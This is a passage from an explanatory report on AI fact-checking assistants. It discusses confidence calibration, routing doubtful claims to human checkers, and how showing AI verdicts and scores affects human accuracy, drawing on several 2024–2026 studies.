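An AI can also express low confidence by declining to give a true-or-false verdict. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied how readers respond to this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 people in the US 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines, another also saw fact checks written by people, and a third also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an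 old model. A fourth group could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answer.

| ChatGPT's answer | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT correctly flagged 90% of the false headlines in their study. They measured its usefulness by discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's answers than among people who saw none, but the difference was not significant. Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

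The human fact checks worked mainly by getting people to believe more of the true headlines, and they left belief in the false ones largely unchanged. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it gave readers little of this help.

ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers also did harm. People's belief in the true headlines that it labelled false fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about false headlines, people's belief in them rose by 9 points and their willingness to share them rose by about 10. But people also became 11 points more willing to share the true headlines that it had confirmed.

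The table makes the rise in belief after an uncertain answer look less like a mistake, because 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. A reader who knew this could have believed every headline that ChatGPT did not label false and been right on 34 of the 40. ChatGPT's answers were therefore quite informative about which headlines were true, but the word "unsure" did not convey this. The harmful effect on belief in false headlines was also measured on only two headlines, and a different two might have given a different result.

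"Uncertain" verdicts have a different meaning in a newer system. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker built on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The system searches the web and scholarly papers, can run code, and may answer "uncertain". It did so on six of 95 claims, and three of the six were true, so "uncertain" here is best read as no evidence either way. Five of the six verdicts relied on web pages, news or forums, so it would have been more useful to tell a human checker that the sources were weak.

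Declining to answer six of the 95 claims did not reduce the number of errors in Yang's test. The system made two mistakes on the 89 claims it answered, and the same model with ordinary web search also made two while answering all 95. These numbers are too small to rank the two systems, but accuracy on answered claims makes the first system look better than it is, because it leaves out the six claims that someone still needs to check.

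### Scores in the systems of 2026

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the signals used to produce confidence scores into consistency signals, such as Jain and colleagues' share of agreeing runs, and self-verification signals, such as a percentage that the model outputs when prompted.

Getting a model's stated confidence takes one extra question instead of dozens of extra runs, but the quality of that confidence varies a lot. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for statements in biographies written by five models. The table compares stated confidence with a score based on whether the model's other answers support the same claim.

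| Model | Stated confidence, single claims | Stated confidence, whole sentences | Support from other answers, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 points | 45 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 points | 48 points | 12 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 17 points | 46 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4o | 9 points | 28 points | 15 points |
| Llama 4 17B | 12 points | 34 points | 10 points |

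Agreement between answers was better calibrated than stated confidence for four of the five models, the exception being GPT-4o. Stated confidence was far worse calibrated for whole sentences than for single claims. One likely reason is that a sentence is wrong if any of its claims is wrong, and the models may not account for this. Showing one percentage per sentence would therefore be especially misleading, and a tool that splits sentences into claims could score each claim instead.

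A model's stated confidence may also fail to distinguish its correct answers from its errors. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) cites work by Wang and Stengel-Eskin on "confidence saturation", in which a model's reported scores become uninformative.

Some of the newest systems look almost perfectly calibrated, but an AI that is rarely wrong can look that way by giving every verdict the same high score. In Yang's test, the GPT-5.4 checker with ordinary web search was right on 93 of the 95 claims, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was only one point. Giving every verdict a score of 98% would have produced a similar gap.

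Yang tested discrimination separately by ranking each system's verdicts from most to least confident and averaging the error rate while moving down the list. A system scores lower, which is better, when its mistakes sit near the bottom. The model scored 0.8% with web search and 0.5% without any tools, although without tools it made three mistakes instead of two and was less well calibrated. With so few mistakes, moving one of them a few places would change which version scored better. As AI checkers improve, researchers will need to test far more claims to find out whether confidence scores can help identify the remaining errors.

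### Showing the score or routing by it

A team can show the score beside the verdict, or hide it and use it only for confidence-based routing. Routing requires much less of both the AI and the checker.

A checker who sees a score has to know whether it is calibrated, compare it with their own confidence and decide how much to doubt the verdict. Most people in the experiment with city photographs did not notice that the scores were wrong. People's confidence in themselves also tends to follow the AI's. Using scores to choose which claims a person checks only requires that the scores rank verdicts correctly by how likely they are to be right. With the inflated scores in the first table, a rule that accepts verdicts above 95% and sends the rest to a person would work as well as one using the calibrated scores, provided the team had chosen the cut-off using claims with known answers.

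An AI fact-checker can also use a hidden confidence score to decide whether to search the web. Wang and colleagues built one based on word probabilities and consistent explanations. It answers directly when its score is high and otherwise searches, more or less deeply. It improved on earlier checkers by up to 15.2% on false claims, which are usually the hardest to verify.

Using confidence scores to decide which cases the AI handles alone leaves less information in the scores for people checking the rest. This may be why showing the score added almost nothing in the large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues once the AI had taken the confident cases. When the remaining scores are as close together as they were for the sentences that Jain and colleagues would leave to people, a team could tell checkers at the start that the AI was unsure about all of them.

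Neither use helps catch errors that the AI makes confidently. In the first table, two of the 20 errors had a score of 96%. Routing would accept both, and a checker who saw "96%" would have good reason to move on. To find such errors, a team would have to take a random sample of high-scoring claims, hide the verdict and score, and mix them in with the doubtful claims that checkers review. The checkers' answers would also show whether the AI's confident verdicts are still as accurate as they were when the team chose the cut-off.

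## Does the best display change with the checker's skill and the AI's accuracy?

The ranking of displays may change when checkers become more skilled, or when the AI is right more often on the sentences they see. Jain and colleagues offer evidence on both points because they ran their fact-checking task in several waves. Throughout, they used the same assistant, drew sentences from the same set of 1,918, and recruited participants from one Prolific pool that gained experience over time.

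### What confidence-based routing added

In the first wave, 475 people without an assistant rated the 1,918 sentences, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

People were nevertheless better on the sentences the AI was least sure about. With a cut-off at 62% confidence, routing sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the majority vote on the 280 and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, significantly better than the AI alone (p = .012). The gain depends on two things:

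gain from routing = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The formula doesn't include people's accuracy on the other sentences, so checkers who are far less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if they are more accurate than the AI on the sentences they receive. The AI scored 27 points lower on the 280 than on the full set, while the human majority scored nine points lower, which put the majority ahead of the AI on the 280.

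The researchers then had 264 people rate the 280 doubtful sentences with the evidence-only display. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of them, and routing with these votes reached 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than with the unaided votes (p = .001).

Both gains are probably slightly overestimated. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for the first wave's ratings, then measured the gain on the same ratings, so the cut-off may partly fit chance patterns in them. Other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the benefit does not require a cut-off of exactly 62%, though the size of the benefit may depend on it.

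Some of the two-point gain from evidence may come from practice. People from earlier waves could take part again, while the unaided votes came from the first wave, when the task was new. Individuals shown only the evidence were right 73.3% of the time in the earlier comparison of ten displays and 75.1% in this wave.

### After the checkers had practised

A later wave supports that suspicion. The researchers opened four new experiments to the whole pool, with about 470 people in each, and had them rate all 1,918 sentences. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the comparison of ten displays.

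The table shows how the displays affected these better checkers. The last column uses majority votes and the same 62% cut-off, and the AI alone would score 87.7% in that column.

| What people saw | Individuals on the 280 doubtful sentences | All sentences, after routing |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Evidence-only | no significant difference from unaided | 90.5% |
| Full display without score | no significant difference from unaided | 89.3% |
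| Full display with score | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Routing still worked on ratings that had not been used to choose the cut-off, although the sentences were the same. The evidence-only display no longer led to a measurable improvement, probably because practised checkers had learned to find for themselves much of what the assistant used to find for them. Similarly, in the bonus study described earlier, evidence helped less when people had a reason to try harder.

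The full display with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy, by about four points (p = .004), whereas in the earlier comparison its help and harm had roughly cancelled out. Better checkers gain less from a right verdict because they would more often have reached it anyway, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them. People with this display were still more accurate than the AI on these sentences.

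It is less certain that practice caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues attribute it to experience with their own task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks, but weaker participants may also have stopped coming back. The gain in majority-vote accuracy is also unclear, because they report the first wave's figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. The later wave scored 85.8% with fewer ratings per sentence.

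### When each display comes out ahead

The figures from the comparison of ten displays allow a rough calculation of how accurate the AI has to be before a different display becomes the better one. Jain and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves. Let p be the share of the sentences shown to checkers on which the AI is right, and suppose that people's accuracy on the AI's right and wrong verdicts stays fixed as p changes. Then

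evidence-only = 79.3 × p + 64.0 × (1 − p)

full display without score = 86 × p + 45 × (1 − p)

AI alone = 100 × p

The researchers report every number here except the 45, which is calculated from the full display's overall accuracy: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395 ≈ 45.

Compared with the evidence-only display, the full display raises checkers' accuracy by 6.7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 19 points when the AI is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, the two displays perform equally when 6.7 × p = 19 × (1 − p), or p is about 74%. The AI alone becomes more accurate than checkers using the evidence-only display when p exceeds about 76%, the solution to 100 × p = 64 + 15.3 × p.

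| AI right on | No assistant | Evidence-only | Full display | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of sentences shown | 66.4% | 71.7% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| 60.5% | 67.4% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 70.3% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 90.0% |

With these rates, the full display is the best of the four only when the AI is right on between 74% and 76% of the sentences, and it never leads by more than half a percentage point. The AI does better alone when its accuracy is above that range, while checkers do better without the verdict when it is below. If the AI is right on less than about 53% of the sentences, checkers do better with no assistant than with the full display.

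If a person must make every decision, the full display is useful in more cases, beating the evidence-only display whenever the AI is right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But requiring a person to decide can add errors. When the AI is right on 90% of the sentences, a checker using the full display gets about eight more wrong per hundred than the AI would alone.

The 74% is uncertain, mainly because the 45% is. If people with the full display were right on 43% of the AI's errors, as the regression suggests, the two displays would perform equally well at about 76%. If they were right on 48%, the displays would perform equally well at about 70%.

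A more accurate AI does not necessarily change which display is best for the sentences routed to people. If the confidence scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 62%, the AI is right on at most 62% of those sentences, however accurate it is on the rest. That is well inside the range where the evidence-only display does best. Improving the AI would mostly leave people fewer sentences to check.

### Why the rates would not stay fixed

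The calculation assumes that a checker is equally accurate on the sentences the AI gets right, whatever mixture of sentences they see. This was not quite true in the first wave. On the full set, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the fixed rates predict 70.1% accuracy for unaided people, but their actual accuracy was 75.1%. Sentences that are easy for the AI are often easy for people too, so people probably stay more accurate than the AI up to a somewhat higher level of AI accuracy than the calculation suggests.

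Other changes would work against them. Someone who sees one right verdict after another has reason to trust the next one more, which would make them more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The AI also makes different kinds of errors as its confidence rises. If the quotations behind a confident mistake all support it, people with the evidence-only display might do much worse than 64%.

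The number of checkers also matters, because the rates are for individuals. With the evidence-only display, majority votes were about nine points more accurate than individual ratings on the doubtful sentences. A team that can get several independent ratings per sentence should therefore send more sentences to people than it would based on the 76% figure.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the best display changes. In the later wave, they tried routing at every cut-off with three displays, and the best cut-off was at most 75% for each. They also varied the display with the level of confidence, so that someone might see only evidence for the most doubtful sentences and a full display for the moderately doubtful ones. This did not improve on routing with a single display, probably because the AI alone already did better than people with a full display on the sentences where that display was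 most useful. This result matches the narrow range in the calculation.

### A newer model and a wider set of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. More than 420 people answered the same questions and could use the internet. Unlike Jain and colleagues, the team chose the cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on another.

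On the 952 test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time, the model 68.9%, and the best combination, which routed each question to either people or the model, 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the model alone could easily be chance, since the researchers estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% probability of detecting it. The model answered at least 93% of the questions in every version, so people could do little to change the total.

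People were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases. A system that picked the right answer whenever either of them gave it would score 77.8%, so routing achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The model's confidence scores were too similar for right and wrong answers to identify the cases where people could help (see the section on confidence scores).

The two sets of factual questions are the closest to fact-checking:

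| | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini | Best routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search, questions that need a web search | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% | not tested |

Routing gained 1.6 points on FACTS Search, the same as in Jain and colleagues' first wave, but that is three more right answers on 180 test questions. The team left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing tests because the model was so accurate that people had almost nothing to add.

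The 12 FACTS Search questions on which people did better than the model were all simple ones that a single search could answer, such as which is the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better on questions that link several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Routing questions by their structure might therefore identify cases where people do better that routing by the model's confidence would miss, although 12 questions are too few to rely on.

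As described earlier, showing people the model's two most likely answers helped mainly on questions the model had got right. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's answer was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On eight of the 30 doubtful factual questions from FACTS Search, neither suggestion was right, and the majority answer was correct without help but wrong when people saw the suggestions.

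The team also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, the person answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. The person saw the model's partial answers but no overall one. On 20 doubtful FACTS Search questions, this produced 11 right answers by majority vote, compared with nine from unaided people and six from the model. The method suits questions made up of separate facts, because a person can look up each missing fact. It failed on every doubtful question about deception, because the model's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

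This design can lose its advantage when the model is more confident. Shi and colleagues used a version of it with Google's Gemini, which filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance on a set of questions about different cultures. In most sessions, the person had nothing left to supply and was in effect reviewing the AI's work. Across all eight datasets, people using this method became 11.5 points more accurate on questions Gemini got right, but their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong.

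### Why routing makes a verdict less useful

Shi and colleagues also tested whether merging people's answers with a model's improved accuracy, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and type of assistance. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test data in each case, the merged answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

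In their results, assistance that revealed the model's answers made people more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Routing then used the model's own answer on 60% to 70% of the questions. Most of the gain disappeared from the final result, because it came on questions the model was already answering correctly, but the loss remained. After routing, people who had seen the three suggested answers were still 7.2 points less accurate than unaided people on questions the model got wrong.

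In a routed system, the person's job is to correct the AI. Their accuracy when the AI is right still matters, as the 60.5% in the fact-checking experiment shows, but it matters less than it does for someone who judges every sentence. This favours showing less of the AI's conclusion in routed systems.

In these tests, people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, a larger share than for GPT-5-mini. People also complemented a model better than another model did. Always picking the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for picking the better of either model's answers and people's. But Shi and colleagues selected tasks that were hard for AI. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a dataset because the model was already nearly perfect on it. The 12.7%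 therefore applies to tasks where people can still improve on the AI's answers, and is little evidence of how common such tasks are.

### Experts and a stronger AI

Better checkers do not always do worse when they see a verdict. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest and paid in full only the specialists who passed this test. The specialists were right on just 60.8% of the hidden claims, since checking a single claim can mean reading several papers closely.

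They then reviewed the work of three AI checkers, each stronger than the last. Whenever an AI disagreed with the current label, the expert read its verdict and reasoning, compared them with the existing reasoning and decided which to keep. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

This was a judgment-first design, because the experts had labelled every claim before they saw any AI verdict, so it is possible to count what the first AI did to their answers:

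| Before the first review | Claims | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and AI both right | 64 | all stayed right |
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | expert switched on 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | expert gave way on 4 |
| Expert and AI both wrong | 16 | all stayed wrong |

The first AI was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73%), so experts and AI together did better than either alone. The experts accepted 80% of the AI's good corrections but only 17% of its bad ones. In the news experiment described earlier, people were about equally likely to adopt the model's label whether or not it matched the reference.

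Several things could explain the difference. The experts knew the subject, could examine evidence for both positions and had money at stake. The AI was also more accurate than they were on these claims, whereas the AI that Jain and colleagues used was less accurate than their practised checkers on the doubtful sentences. An AI's verdict helps checkers more when the AI is more accurate than they are, whatever their skill.

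The experiment has weaknesses as evidence for showing verdicts. The experts returned to the same claims several times, and no group did so without an AI, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so a checker or an AI that tends to reject claims would do well on this set. The design also takes a lot of expert time, more than 400 hours for 944 claims. About two thirds of the experts' time on the test claims went into the first round of independent checking, and the later rounds took less time because fewer claims were in dispute.

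### What stronger models imply

People can add less as models improve. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, so even perfect routing could not gain more than 1.7 percentage points. As described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that sending people the statements GPT-5.6 Sol was doubtful about would gain less than half a point.

It also becomes harder to tell who is right. When Huang and colleagues ran their checker on two older fact-checking datasets, it appeared to be right on 84.6% and 82.0% of the claims. They then examined where the checker disagreed with the datasets' labels and attributed most of the disagreements to wrong, ambiguous or poorly supported labels, which raised the estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. More than three fifths of the checker's apparent errors were probably not errors.

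*NewsBench* (2026), which compared an AI judge with expert fact-checkers on claims in AI news reporting, found something similar. The AI was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one. Its F1 score, averaged equally across labels, was 0.69. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

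Labeling mistakes like these distort comparisons between displays. They can make the full display look more harmful than it is, and the distortion grows as the AI's real errors become rarer. To address this, Huang and colleagues store the reasoning behind each label in their dataset, so that a later checker or AI can challenge the label with better evidence.
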